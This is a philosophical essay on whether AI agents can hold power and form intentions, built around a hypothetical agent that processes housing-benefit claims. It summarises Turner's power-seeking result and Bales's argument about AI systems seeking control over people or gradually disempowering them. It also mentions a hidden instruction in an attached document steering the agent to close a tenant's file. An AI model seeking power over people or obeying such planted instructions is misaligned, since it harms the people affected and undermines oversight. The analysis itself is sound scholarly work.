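Computer scientists have measured abilities without deciding whether the thing that has them can think. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a quantity that they called empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel. A system sends a signal by acting, and the signal arrives as a later state of the world. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, or

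E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the system's action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is how much information the state carries about the action. The maximum is over all the ways the system might choose its actions. If each action reliably leads to a different state, E is the base-2 logarithm of the number of those states.

Suppose the housing agent can do four things with a file: settle the claim, send it to an official, ask for more documents or leave it in the queue. If these produce four distinguishable outcomes, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If a database fault makes a request for documents look the same as a file left in the queue, only three outcomes remain and empowerment drops to 1.58 bits. If the database assigned outcomes at random whatever the agent did, empowerment would be zero.

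The permissions to suspend payments and close files add two more outcomes, which raises the agent's empowerment to log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. The measure avoids the exercise fallacy because the maximum covers everything the agent might do, including using these permissions, which it has never done.

It also partly answers Parietti, since the formula doesn't contain the word "can". But some circularity remains, because whoever uses the formula must first list the actions open to the system, and that list already states what the system can do.

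Empowerment is also limited because it counts outcomes without weighing their importance. Being able to change the colour of a label on the office's screens could add as much to the agent's empowerment as being able to stop a family's rent payments. Lukes points out that he has the power to move currents of air when he speaks, but nobody would consider that comparable to a judge's power to impose a death sentence.

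Alexander Turner and colleagues use goals instead of counting outcomes. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) they define a quantity written in capitals as POWER. Their definition imagines a system that may want anything, and asks how well it could do on average from its present position. A reward function R gives each state of the world a value. If we draw R at random from some distribution, then

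POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is an average over the reward functions, and V\*(s) is the total reward from state s onwards under the best possible course of action. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the system can no longer affect.

In the housing case, suppose that each outcome for a file is permanent and that its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, independently of the others. A system that can reach only one outcome gets 0.5 on average, so its POWER is 0.5. With n outcomes it can choose the best, which is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Four outcomes give 0.80, and the two unused permissions bring the total to six, which raises POWER to 6/7, or about 0.86.

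The calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent has any of the goals in the average, would be better off if it reached one, or could explain its choice to a tenant. POWER is therefore close to Morriss's idea and doesn't require intentions, interests or answerability. But it is calculated from the best possible choices, so it measures what a perfect chooser could do from a certain position, and a badly designed agent with the same permissions would get the same score.

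In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025), Jinyeop Song, Jeff Gore and Max Kleiman-Weiner come closer to measuring the abilities of particular systems. They use records of an agent's interactions to estimate how much information its actions carry about later states. In language games and web-browsing tasks, this estimate correlated strongly with how well agents performed. The method doesn't need a list of tasks, which makes it useful for testing general-purpose systems. But the records contain only what an agent did and would omit any permission it never used, so anyone who treated the estimate as the whole of an agent's power would commit the exercise fallacy.

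### A program with a vote

Voting power is easier to measure than most abilities. On a board of five that decides by simple majority, a member is decisive if the other four split two against two, because the motion then passes or fails with her vote. The other four can vote in 2⁴ = 16 ways and split evenly in 6 of them, so each member is decisive in 6/16 = 0.375 of the combinations. This measure goes back to Lionel Penrose and John Banzhaf. It is based on the ways in which members might vote, while the formula of Shapley and Shubik is based on the orders in which they might join a side.

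If one seat now goes to an AI system that always copies the chair, the chair in effect casts two votes and gets her way unless the other three members all vote against her. Those three can vote in eight ways, and the chair is decisive in the six where they disagree with one another (6/8 = 0.75). Each of the other three is decisive only if the chair is on one side and the two remaining members are together on the other. That happens in 2 of 8 combinations, so their figure falls from 0.375 to 0.25. Each loses a third of their power, although their votes and the rules have not changed.

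The chair gained power because the program deferred to her, not because it lacked judgement. A human member who always deferred to her would have had the same effect. If the program instead always voted yes, whatever the motion, it would show no more judgement than before, yet each of the four human members would be decisive if exactly one of the other three voted yes. This happens in 3 of 8 combinations, which is 0.375 again.

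Real voters defer as well. Dowding cites studies of US state supreme courts in which the judges vote in order of seniority. Decisions in these courts go with the first voters more often than in courts that use reverse or random order.

The copying program's own power is harder to judge. Its seat still has 0.375, meaning that a different vote from that seat would change the result in 6 of 16 combinations. Researchers who study voting call this *a priori* power because it depends on the rules alone, and it resembles what Morriss calls ability. But a program that can only copy has no options once the chair has voted, so the seat's power belongs to the chair, or to whoever can change the program. If the program reads the board papers and could vote either way, it passes the minimal test for an ability, and there is no arithmetical reason to treat its 0.375 differently from anyone else's.

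In 2025, news reports described a real board of this kind, at Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, where an AI system had a vote. However, a title and a vote are only the vehicle of power. How much the system could do with them would depend on whether its vote counted in law, how the other directors voted, and who could alter its instructions between meetings.

### The permissions that nobody removed

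The office could test whether the housing agent can close files, which neither the clean log nor the permission shows. It could run a copy of the agent on invented files, tell it to close one, and see whether it finds the right command and the file closes. Success would establish the ability. To establish ableness, the office would also have to check that the permission works on the live system and that no other program would stop the command.

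The agent might refuse to close the file because its training or its instructions forbid it. Lukes says that we need to know officials' formal powers, but also what they can really do for us or to us, given their situation and character. We may also need to know what they might do in unexpected circumstances, under pressure or when behaving irrationally. Likewise, an agent that refuses a plain order from a tester might still close a file after misreading a tenant's letter, or after somebody hid an instruction in an attached document. A hundred refusals in ordinary tests would show that the agent is unlikely to close files, but would fall far short of showing that it can't.

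Software makes it unusually easy to see how much of this power comes from outside the holder. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability narrow if it depends only on its holder's internal makeup, and wide if it also depends on the surroundings. Exact duplicates have the same narrow abilities, and programs, unlike human beings, have exact duplicates. If the city installed one copy of the agent with permission to close files and another without it, the copies would share every narrow ability, but only the first could cut off a tenant's claim. An official could take this power away in a minute by revoking the permission, without altering the agent.

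Suppose she does so and the tenants never hear of it. They still hurry to send in their papers because they believe the agent closes incomplete files. On Morriss's account, the agent no longer has the power they fear. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) quotes a comparable case from the sociologist Dennis Wrong. A man with paranoid delusions refuses to leave his house because he thinks his neighbours will attack him, and we wouldn't say they have power over him. The tenants are more reasonable than this man, since their belief used to be true, but their hurry is no longer evidence of what the agent can do to them.

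### Whether one party's gain is another's loss

When the chair of the imaginary board gained power, her colleagues lost some. If power always worked this way, every new ability of the housing agent would reduce somebody else's power. Bales examines an argument of this form on a much larger scale. The first premise is that power has a "dual nature", so that whenever one party gains some, another loses some. The second is that AI systems will gain power. The conclusion is that human beings will therefore lose it.

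Bales replies that the argument confuses two kinds of power. Domination, which he understands as illegitimate power over someone, has a dual nature because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated, but this is not true of power to do things. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and so able to do more, and her patients also become able to do more because they are well. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money, technology and the like are useful for almost any goal. That is a claim about power to do things, so it does not directly imply anything about what human beings lose.

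The housing agent is an example of the harmless case. It can read a thousand applications in an afternoon, which no official could do before. If tenants now get their money in days instead of months, they can do more too.

Bales describes two ways in which such a gain could still reduce what people can do. First, a system may acquire its power by taking limited resources, which are then unavailable to others. Second, it may use its power in ways that restrict what others can do. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that someone who plants trees or poisons a forest decides the "possibilities and burdens" of later generations. Both could happen at the housing office. If the agent settles claims quickly from a fixed annual fund, the money may run out before people apply in autumn. If it closes a tenant's file, she can no longer claim at all. The agent doesn't have to want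 anyone to be worse off in either case.

Power to do things could also turn into power over people. An AI system might seek control of human beings to use their labour or to stop them from interfering with it. Bales thinks this argument works only if the system is strong enough to control people but still weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. Force must also serve it better than trade, and Bales points out that people would probably retaliate against force, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. The argument also depends heavily on the scope of the system's goals. A system that must make as much money as possible for ever might have reason to reshape civilisation, but one that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute has little reason to do so.

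These conclusions depend on Bales's assumptions, made for the sake of argument, that AI systems will seek and acquire substantial power and that their goals won't include respect for human flourishing. He himself guesses that they won't seek power insatiably. But his distinction between the two kinds of power holds even if the assumptions are false, and designers can act on it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes an objective that rewards AI agents for increasing what human beings can do, with extra weight on those who can do least. An agent with this objective would have a reason to keep a tenant's file open.

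The housing agent is closer to a possibility that Bales mentions in a note and leaves for other work. Many systems with narrow goals, each with a little power over people, might together leave those people unable to run their own lives, without any single system seizing power. After five years of approving the agent's recommendations, the officials at the housing office may still have all their formal powers but no longer remember how to assess a claim.

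## Whether power requires intention

Dahl's measure M doesn't depend on what the holder intends, and Morriss's account requires at most that the holder be able to form an intention. Many other writers include the holder's will or wishes in their definition of power. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the chance of carrying out one's own will in a social relationship, even against resistance. Bertrand Russell, whom Lukes quotes, called it "the production of intended effects". Dennis Wrong, the sociologist who described the man afraid of his neighbours, limits it to effects on other people that the holder intends and foresees. In *Making the Social World*, the philosopher John Searle holds that one person has power over another if he can intentionally get her to do what he wants, whether or not she wants to do it.

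Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, discuss two further definitions. Brian Barry defines power as a person's ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, "in the direction he desires". Dowding distinguishes outcome power from social power. Outcome power is an actor's ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes. Social power is the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure" of other actors to bring about or help bring about outcomes, for instance by bribing or threatening them.

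Taken literally, Russell's definition commits what Morriss calls the exercise fallacy, because it implies that a minister who bans nothing has no power to ban. A fairer reading is that he means the ability to produce intended effects. Even on that reading, Russell's definition requires intention, while Barry's requires desire. A judge who hates a mandatory prison sentence intends to impose it when she reads it out, but she doesn't desire it. Lukes and Haglund point out that a judge's own wants are supposed to be irrelevant to her rulings, so a definition based on desire poorly fits the power of her office.

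Dowding defines outcome power without reference to intention or desire. If a program can count as an actor, it could have outcome power simply because it can keep a tenant's file from an official. It would have social power only if it could act deliberately.

### The argument from luck and causation

The best reason for requiring intention is that we seem to need it to tell power apart from luck and from merely causing something. The argument has four premises:

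1. People sometimes get what they want without doing anything to bring it about, and this is luck rather than power.
2. People sometimes cause things that they have no power to bring about.
3. A definition of power must therefore exclude both lucky people and mere causes.
4. Only a requirement of intention excludes both, because a lucky person doesn't produce the outcome and a mere cause doesn't aim at it.

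It follows that power requires intention.

Two of Abizadeh's examples support the premise about causes. In the first, a would-be leader orders her followers to march, and they loudly refuse. She caused the shouting, but it would be perverse to call it a display of her power. The second varies his case of the man who takes out his wallet to give alms and is robbed. This time the man is an undercover police officer who shows his wallet to draw out a known mugger. He makes the same movement with the same result, yet he has exercised power in getting himself robbed, and the obvious difference is that he meant it to happen.

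Barry defines a person's luck as the probability that she gets what she wants without trying, and her decisiveness as how much that probability rises if she tries. Suppose a city's landlords want the council to pay rent support directly to them, and its tenants want the money to go to tenants. If neither group lobbies, the council has a 90% chance of paying the landlords. This rises to 95% if only the landlords lobby and falls to 50% if only the tenants do. The landlords then have luck of 0.90 and decisiveness of 0.05, while the tenants have luck of 0.10 and decisiveness of 0.40. The landlords can expect to get their way more often, although the tenants can do more to change the result by lobbying.

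Decisiveness has the same form as Dahl's M, except that the outcome must be one the person wants. Barry doesn't equate it with power, because it depends on what everybody else happens to want. On his view, people have more power the more opposition they can overcome, so the landlords' power depends on how they would do against a hostile council. Lukes and Haglund illustrate Barry's point by saying that if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier but no more powerful.

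Dowding's definition of power includes the same idea. He takes a person's power to be the probability that she gets what she wants if she acts, across possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other people prefer.

### Capitalists who get their way without acting

Luck in this sense need not be accidental. Dowding's main example, which draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, is the position of capitalists in a democracy. Governments must win elections every few years, so they can't accept the short-term costs of moving to a socialist economy. Capitalists get what they want without having to act, and Dowding calls such people systematically lucky. He allows that they may also be powerful, but thinks this is a separate factual question, which we could settle by seeing whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests.

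He has a good reason for insisting on the distinction. He wants to avoid what he calls the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them. A city's tenants may fail to organise because each would rather leave the others to attend meetings and pay subscriptions. The landlords would benefit even if they had done nothing to cause this.

Lukes and Haglund reply that systematic luck is hardly luck, since the word suggests chance or fate. Dowding has an answer in an interview with Boag for the magazine *New Philosopher*, where he compares someone who wins $1,000 at odds of ten million to one with someone who wins $1 million at a thousand to one. Most people would call the second winner luckier, though her win was far more probable, so luck can't simply be improbability.

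Their other objections are harder to answer. Following Barry, they argue that capitalists constrain politicians just by doing normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on how much capitalists invest. They also point out that a person can be lucky to have a position and still have the power that comes with it. An heiress who inherits her father's newspapers can decide what they print. Finally, capitalists have less power in some countries than in others, partly because of political decisions about welfare and income. If we call their advantage luck, we may stop asking who made those decisions.

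Dowding's distinction between luck and social power can also depend on a small detail. Suppose a company will move abroad if its taxes rise, and the government knows this and so doesn't raise them. By Dowding's definitions, the company is merely lucky. If the government doesn't know and the company tells it, the company has used social power, because giving people information is one way of changing their incentives. In *Power obsessed*, Bosworth (2021) remarks that the company goes from being lucky to governing "in a puff of definitional smoke". He thinks it matters much more whether the company can make a credible threat, which means committing itself to leave in circumstances where it would otherwise have stayed.

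Abizadeh would say that the company's owner has power even if he says nothing. The owner wants only to maximise profits and wouldn't intend the damage his leaving would do. But the government keeps taxes low because it expects him to leave if it raises them. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory power*, the power to obtain welcome outcomes other than by one's own intentional actions.

His clearest example is a mafia godfather whose men know what he wants without being told. They kill a police officer who is building a case against him before he has even heard of the investigation, so he can't have intended the killing. Yet a gangster who has to give orders and check that they are obeyed would envy the godfather.

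The godfather example also suggests a way to tell power from luck without asking about intentions. To test a person's power, Barry and Dowding ask what would happen if other people wanted something different. We can instead ask whether the outcome would change if the person herself wanted something different. If the godfather had wanted police officers left alone, his men would have left this one alone. If Mexico wanted something that the United States opposed, American policy would probably stay the same. So the godfather has power, while Mexico is lucky in this respect. This counts against the fourth premise, because intention is not the only thing that excludes luck. But we can apply this test only to a holder who wants things.

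The two sides have not settled the dispute. In 2021 Lukes summed it up as "Dowding appeals to luck; I claim it is likely to be power." Dowding's reply to critics of his book is titled *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*. The phrase suits the capitalists well, because a single investor who takes her money abroad barely affects a government, but thousands who do so can wreck its budget without ever meeting or forming a plan.

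### Effects that nobody intended

Dowding's capitalists get what they want without acting and without intending to, but these two conditions can occur separately. The Bush administration exercised power intentionally by declining to act when it refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. An investor who sells her shares in a factory acts, but may not know that she is putting strangers out of work. Lukes and Haglund consider both to be exercises of power.

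Lukes gives other examples of unintended effects. Powerful people make others deferential without meaning to, and pollsters can influence the elections they are only trying to predict. A follower of Russell could reply that these are side effects of power rather than exercises of it. On this view, a king may exercise power when he signs a decree, but not when his presence makes a nervous page drop a tray.

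Lukes distinguishes three kinds of unawareness: people may not know their real motive, how others interpret what they do, or what its consequences are. A manager who blocks a colleague's promotion out of envy, while believing that he is protecting standards, still intends to block it, so his ignorance of his motive is no problem for Russell. But if his staff mistake a joke for an order and cancel a project, he has produced an effect that he never intended. Lukes sees no special difficulty in identifying power here. He finds ignorance of consequences much harder, and uses two cases to decide when it matters.

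In one case, a drug company sells a medicine that turns out to be dangerous. Its scientists and managers didn't know this, but they could have taken steps to find out. Lukes thinks the company still exercised a power of life and death over the public. In the other case, cigarette companies sold their products before anybody supposed that smoking might be harmful. He thinks they did not exercise this power, because nobody could have known what cigarettes were doing to smokers.

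None of these companies intended to harm its customers. If every exercise of power had to be intended, the drug company would be in the same position as the early cigarette makers, and it doesn't seem to be. Lukes explains the difference by connecting power with responsibility, including responsibility for what one failed to find out. The difference may also have an explanation that doesn't involve blame. A burglar who doesn't know a safe's combination can turn the dial to each of the right numbers, but we would hesitate to say that he has the power to open the safe. Similarly, the early cigarette makers could have stopped selling cigarettes, but they couldn't choose to save lives by doing so, because they didn't know that cigarettes were deadly. The drug company could have found out about the harm, so it is more like a burglar who has the combination in his pocket but hasn't looked at it.

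On this explanation, knowledge matters because control depends on it. In Gilabert's terms, the early cigarette makers could voluntarily determine whether to sell cigarettes, but arguably not whether smokers lived or died.

Lukes's verdict on the cigarette makers is less convincing if we want to know what can harm us. Cigarettes were just as deadly before anyone suspected them, and a historian asking who affected how long people lived would have to include the companies that sold them. Lukes says that talk of an exercise of power seems to lose its point when nobody could have known the effects. That is true if we want to hold somebody responsible, but a smoker's widow might reasonably say that the companies had a terrible power over her husband and that nobody knew it.

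### Wanting the outcome without aiming at it

A weaker requirement is that holders of power favour what they bring about, whether or not they intend it. In *Power and Intention*, White (1971) argues that the debate over intention exaggerates how far people's actions result from reasoning. He concludes that exercising power normally requires only a "favorable attitude" to the effects. He chose the term for its generality, which he accepts makes a precise analysis of power impossible.

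Abizadeh borrows White's example of a prime minister who has to act when she can't predict what will follow. She may act from habit, from a rule of thumb or because she thinks procedure requires it, without aiming at any particular result. If power were limited to intended effects, she would have power over her decision but not over any of its results, which Abizadeh rightly finds absurd.

Abizadeh nevertheless tries to be more exact than White thought possible. On his account, someone exercises power through an action only if they favour the outcome, they bring it about through what they intentionally do, and their favouring it helps to explain the intention they act on. He gives the example of a film mogul who coerces women into sex by threatening their careers. As a result, people on his sets become afraid to question his artistic judgement, and years later he goes to prison. The mogul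 plans neither result, but he likes being deferred to, and he likes it because of the same wish to subordinate women that leads him to coerce them. Abizadeh therefore counts the deference as an exercise of the mogul's power, but not the imprisonment.

The requirement is harder to defend when people don't care about the results at all. Abizadeh imagines a tyrant whose only aim is to carry out the instructions of his religious adviser. The tyrant is indifferent to his subjects, though their welfare depends entirely on him. Abizadeh says that the tyrant exercises immense power over them, because he favours his own actions having an effect, and so favours all the consequences, whatever they are. Abizadeh says much the same of a senior civil servant who cares only about following the correct procedure.

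But a civil servant might not care whether her decisions have any effect. She follows the procedure and would be just as content if her rulings were never carried out. People whose lives depend on those rulings have as much reason to think her powerful as they would if she cared. Abizadeh could reply that she still holds power, because if she came to want a certain outcome she could get it. This is a good reply, but it makes her attitude to the actual outcomes irrelevant to whether she has power, and requires only that she be able to want something.

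### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Theorists who say that power requires intention may mean that every exercise of power must be intended, that some exercises must be, or that the holder must be capable of forming intentions. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the others.

The natural reading of Russell and Wrong, and of Dowding's definition of social power, is that every exercise of power must be intended. This claim is the least plausible, because the drug company, the prime minister and the mogul whose staff defer to him all seem to exercise power through effects they didn't intend.

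It is more plausible that a holder of power must be able to get at least some of the results it intends. Lukes and Haglund make a related point about interests when they write, "I am hardly powerful if I invariably lose." Abizadeh tests this with a case based on the Roman comedies of Plautus. A household god arranges things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly he treats her well, and whenever he tries to treat her well he treats her badly. Because his intentions always fail, Abizadeh concludes that he isn't exercising power. Yet how the slave lives depends entirely on what he tries to do, so she has good reason to pay attention to his moods.

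Later the master notices the pattern and starts trying to do the opposite of what he would like. Abizadeh says that the master now exercises power, although the results are still unintended. This seems doubtful, because the master has found an indirect way of doing what he intends, like Riker's father, who could keep his son at home by telling him to go swimming. His later success is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that some exercises of power must be intended. The slave's earlier dependence on him is a better counterexample, at least for anyone who wants to know who can affect her.

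Abizadeh himself requires only that the holder be able to act on intentions. The cases so far neither refute nor support this requirement, because the godfather, the mogul, the master and the people who run the drug company can all form intentions. A fair test would compare two holders with the same effects on people and the same control over them, only one of which can form intentions.

The argument from luck and causation doesn't supply such a test. Barry defines luck as getting what you want without trying, so a thing that wants nothing can't be lucky, and we don't need intention to separate its power from its luck. We would still have to separate its power from mere causation. Unlike the man giving alms, the undercover officer would have kept his wallet in his pocket if showing it had not been likely to attract the mugger. His action depended on its likely effect. Intention certainly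 produces this kind of dependence, but the example doesn't show that only intention can.

Suppose the housing agent has no intentions, leaving aside whether that is true of AI systems. It reads handwriting badly, so it leaves handwritten applications at the bottom of the queue, and elderly tenants wait months for their money. Nobody at the company or the housing office intended this or has noticed.

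If every exercise of power must be intended, nobody has exercised power over these tenants by delaying their money. The agent can't have intended the delay, and the designers and the office didn't. On this view, the delay is just bad luck for the tenants, even if it happens every week for years.

If having power only requires being able to get some intended results, the agent still has no power, because it can't intend any. But the housing office intends many of the results it gets from the scheme, so the delay could count as an unintended exercise of the office's power. On Lukes's view, the delay would count if the office could have found out about the problem, as the drug company could have found out about its medicine.

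If a holder of power only has to be the kind of thing that can intend, the agent has no power, however many cases it decides. Under the same condition, the people at the office could have power over the tenants even if the scheme frustrated every aim they had for it, just as the master's efforts frustrated his aims before he understood them. So all three claims deny power to an agent without intentions and disagree only about the people around it. Anyone who thinks such an agent has power over the tenants at the bottom of its queue has to reject all three.

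## Whether AI agents have intentions

The housing agent may have intentions. Researchers who study AI systems tend to avoid saying outright that these systems have them. In a paper on manipulation, for example, researchers write only that a system acts "as if" it were pursuing an incentive. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that it is unclear what this means.

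Accounts of intention can be thin or demanding. On a thin account, a system intends an outcome if its choices depend on that outcome in the right way, whatever the system is like inside. Intentions in this sense are functional intentions. A demanding account also requires, for example, that the system commit itself to plans, be able to reflect on its reasons, or be conscious.

### Predicting an agent from its goals

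We often predict what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance". An official takes this stance if she assumes that the housing agent wants a complete file and has noticed that a payslip is missing, and so expects it to write to the tenant. She would learn much less about what the agent will do by studying the billions of calculations inside the language model.

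Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses Dennett's idea to define the most basic kind of goal-directedness. The definition excludes a pocket calculator, because there is no state that it keeps seeking or maintaining. We gain nothing by supposing that it wants to get its sums right. But we can sometimes understand a chess program better by supposing that it wants to capture its opponent's queen.

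Dennett held that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is by definition an intentional system. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, distinguishes this from a more cautious view, on which successful prediction is only evidence of intentions, just as a driving licence is only evidence that somebody can drive. List thinks we have good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires. He defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to achieve.

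If successful prediction is only evidence of intention, it can mislead us. We can easily predict a remote-controlled toy car that keeps heading for a gap in a hedge by supposing that it wants to get into the garden, but the child holding the controls is the one who wants that. The housing agent's goals may likewise belong to its designers. To find out, we have to identify the thing whose choices depend on the outcome.

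### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way, and tests for this by experiment. In its simplest example, a mouse on ice can go left or right to look for cheese. The mouse reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other side, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70 chance of getting the cheese, compared with 0.30 for going left. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

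Kenton and colleagues deny that a thermostat is an agent. If somebody altered the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They argue similarly about most systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. The behaviour of these systems is fixed once training ends, so the agent is the training process rather than the trained system.

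The housing agent's language model is fixed by the time the city uses it, but it can respond to a change that it reads about without further training. If the housing agent reads in a notice that the command for settling a claim now sends the file to an official, it can use a different command. Ward and colleagues make this point about GPT-4, a language model from 2023, which adapted to new information in its instructions. This ability seems to count against the view that the company, and not its software, is the agent in the housing office.

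The notice also helps to show whether the goal lies in the agent or in its designers. If only the agent receives the notice, any adjustment takes place in the agent. The toy car fails this test because it changes course only after the child has learned that the gap has moved. The agent might still miss changes it isn't told about, as people do, but Kenton and colleagues ask only how a system would behave if it were aware of the change.

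### Guaranteeing the outcome

A system that adapts in this way has some goal, but we may not know which results of its actions it is aiming for. Ward and colleagues propose a test to identify them. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were guaranteed to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

In general, let π be the way an agent behaves, π′ another way it could have behaved, and O an outcome that π brings about. In simplified form, the agent intends O if there is some π′ for which

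V(π) ≤ V(π′, with O as π would have made it)

Here V is the value the agent expects, given its own beliefs and goals. The inequality means that once O is guaranteed, the agent has no reason to prefer π to π′. The full definition allows several outcomes to be guaranteed together, and only in some circumstances, but no more than is needed to make π′ as good as π. This limit excludes side effects that happen to accompany the intended result.

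Suppose the housing agent's goal is to end cases. It gets one point for each case that ends and loses a tenth of a point for each settlement it recommends, because recommendations take time. Out of a hundred cases, ninety will end if it recommends settlements, and thirty of those would end even if it didn't. Recommending a settlement is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points on average, and leaving a case alone is worth 0.3, so the agent recommends settlements. If the same ninety cases were going to end without a recommendation, leaving cases alone would be worth 0.9, and the agent would stop recommending settlements. It therefore recommends them with the intention of ending cases. This intention covers only the sixty cases that end because of its recommendation.

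We can apply the same test to a tenant keeping her home. If the agent gets no points for this outcome, guaranteeing it would leave the value of doing nothing at 0.3, and the agent would still recommend settlements. The agent then doesn't intend to keep tenants in their homes, even if it does so every day.

The test also excludes harm that an agent foresees but doesn't aim at. In another example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. Similarly, the housing agent might put handwritten applications last because they are slow to read, knowing that elderly tenants will wait months as a result. By this test it would not intend the delay, but it would under lawyers' broader notion of indirect intent,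 which includes side effects that are almost certain. Someone who defines power as the production of intended effects has to decide which notion to use.

### Running the test on real systems

Nobody can determine an AI system's goals by reading its program, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of their definition that relies only on observed behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. Ward and colleagues prove that this version is equivalent to the original if the system always does what best serves its goals, whatever the observer changes, and departs from its usual behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

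They apply the test to a program that other researchers had trained to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was put directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for what it did. A program trained with coins in many places did change course to get them. The people who trained the first program wanted it to collect coins, so we can't assume that a system has the goals its designers meant it to have.

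Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it dropped hints about long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when they had the user say "banana" at the start, but continued when the user said "apple" instead. They conclude that it intended to make the user say "banana". GPT-4 is now old, but the example shows how simple the test can be.

Their last example is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or may have made avoiding harm matter more to it than being helpful. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. Both explanations are better than a naive reading of the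 test, which implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him.

The housing office would face the same difficulty. It could give a copy of the agent a hundred invented cases, with a notice that every case will end on Friday whatever happens. If the copy stopped recommending settlements, it might have been aiming to end cases, or it might have taken the notice to mean that the city had run out of money. If it kept recommending them, ending cases could still be one of its reasons, alongside helping tenants. The office would then have to guarantee both results before it could expect the recommendations to change.

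Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural test also covers a very broad range of systems. They think it fits best where a system behaves like a rational agent with a reliable model of what causes what, and they are unsure how far language models meet this description. Chai and Railton describe these models' reasoning about hypothetical situations as relatively shallow. A functional intention may therefore be more or less firm, depending on how reliably the system's choices follow the outcome when its circumstances change.

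### Plans, reflection and consciousness

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that intending to do something later means more than preferring it now. Someone who intends to visit her sister on Saturday has settled the question, so she stops weighing alternatives, turns down other invitations for that day and looks up trains. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts and set aside intentions for the future.

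An AI agent can do much of what Bratman describes. The housing agent might note on Monday that it will recommend £800 for a tenant once her payslip arrives. On Thursday it would read the note, not reopen the question, and count the £800 as spent when it looks at other cases. If somebody deletes the note, the commitment may disappear, but people with poor memories also depend on their diaries. On a functional reading of Bratman's view, the agent has a plan if the note controls its later choices in this way, but the note isn't enough if a commitment also requires the agent to feel bound by it.

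Dung helps separate these capacities by describing agency along five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less of one in others.

| Dimension | What it involves | The housing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain results in many situations; at a higher level, choosing actions by the expected value of their outcomes | Reaches the basic level if it keeps working towards the end of a case when something goes wrong |
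| Autonomy | Starting to act without a person's prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Starts work when an application arrives, but on a task that people set |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without somebody else's help | Has more in cases that go through on its recommendation than in those that reach an official |
| Planning | Making choices that depend on one another over a long period | Can follow one case for weeks |
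| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Disputed |

A system at the higher level of goal-directedness chooses actions by their outcomes. A system with only habits has learned which actions tend to work in which situations, without representing the results that make them worthwhile. If the housing agent had only a habit of recommending settlements, it would probably keep recommending them after reading that the cases would end anyway, while a system that chooses by outcomes could stop at once.

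Dung places intentions proper under the fifth dimension. He proposes that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, treating them as reasons and endorsing or revising them. He requires reflection because our brains also make calculations, such as how to move a hand to catch a cup, that we don't usually regard as our reasons.

The housing agent can produce the same words that such reflection would. It can explain that it recommended £800 because the tenant's income fell, and change the figure when an official points out that the scheme ignores such falls. But it might have made up the explanation afterwards. The office could check by changing the income in the file and seeing whether the recommendation changes. A change would show that income affected the recommendation, but it wouldn't show that the agent had treated income as a reason, or what it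 would take for a machine to do so. Dung leaves open whether reflection is necessary for intentional agency or only one way of having it.

He also assumes that intentional agency doesn't require consciousness, and says this is controversial. Searle, whose definition of power requires a person to intentionally get others to do what he wants, took a more demanding view of the mind. In his best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rule book for matching Chinese symbols, and his written answers seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. If he was right, the housing agent doesn't understand that it is recommending a settlement, so it can hardly intend to recommend one.

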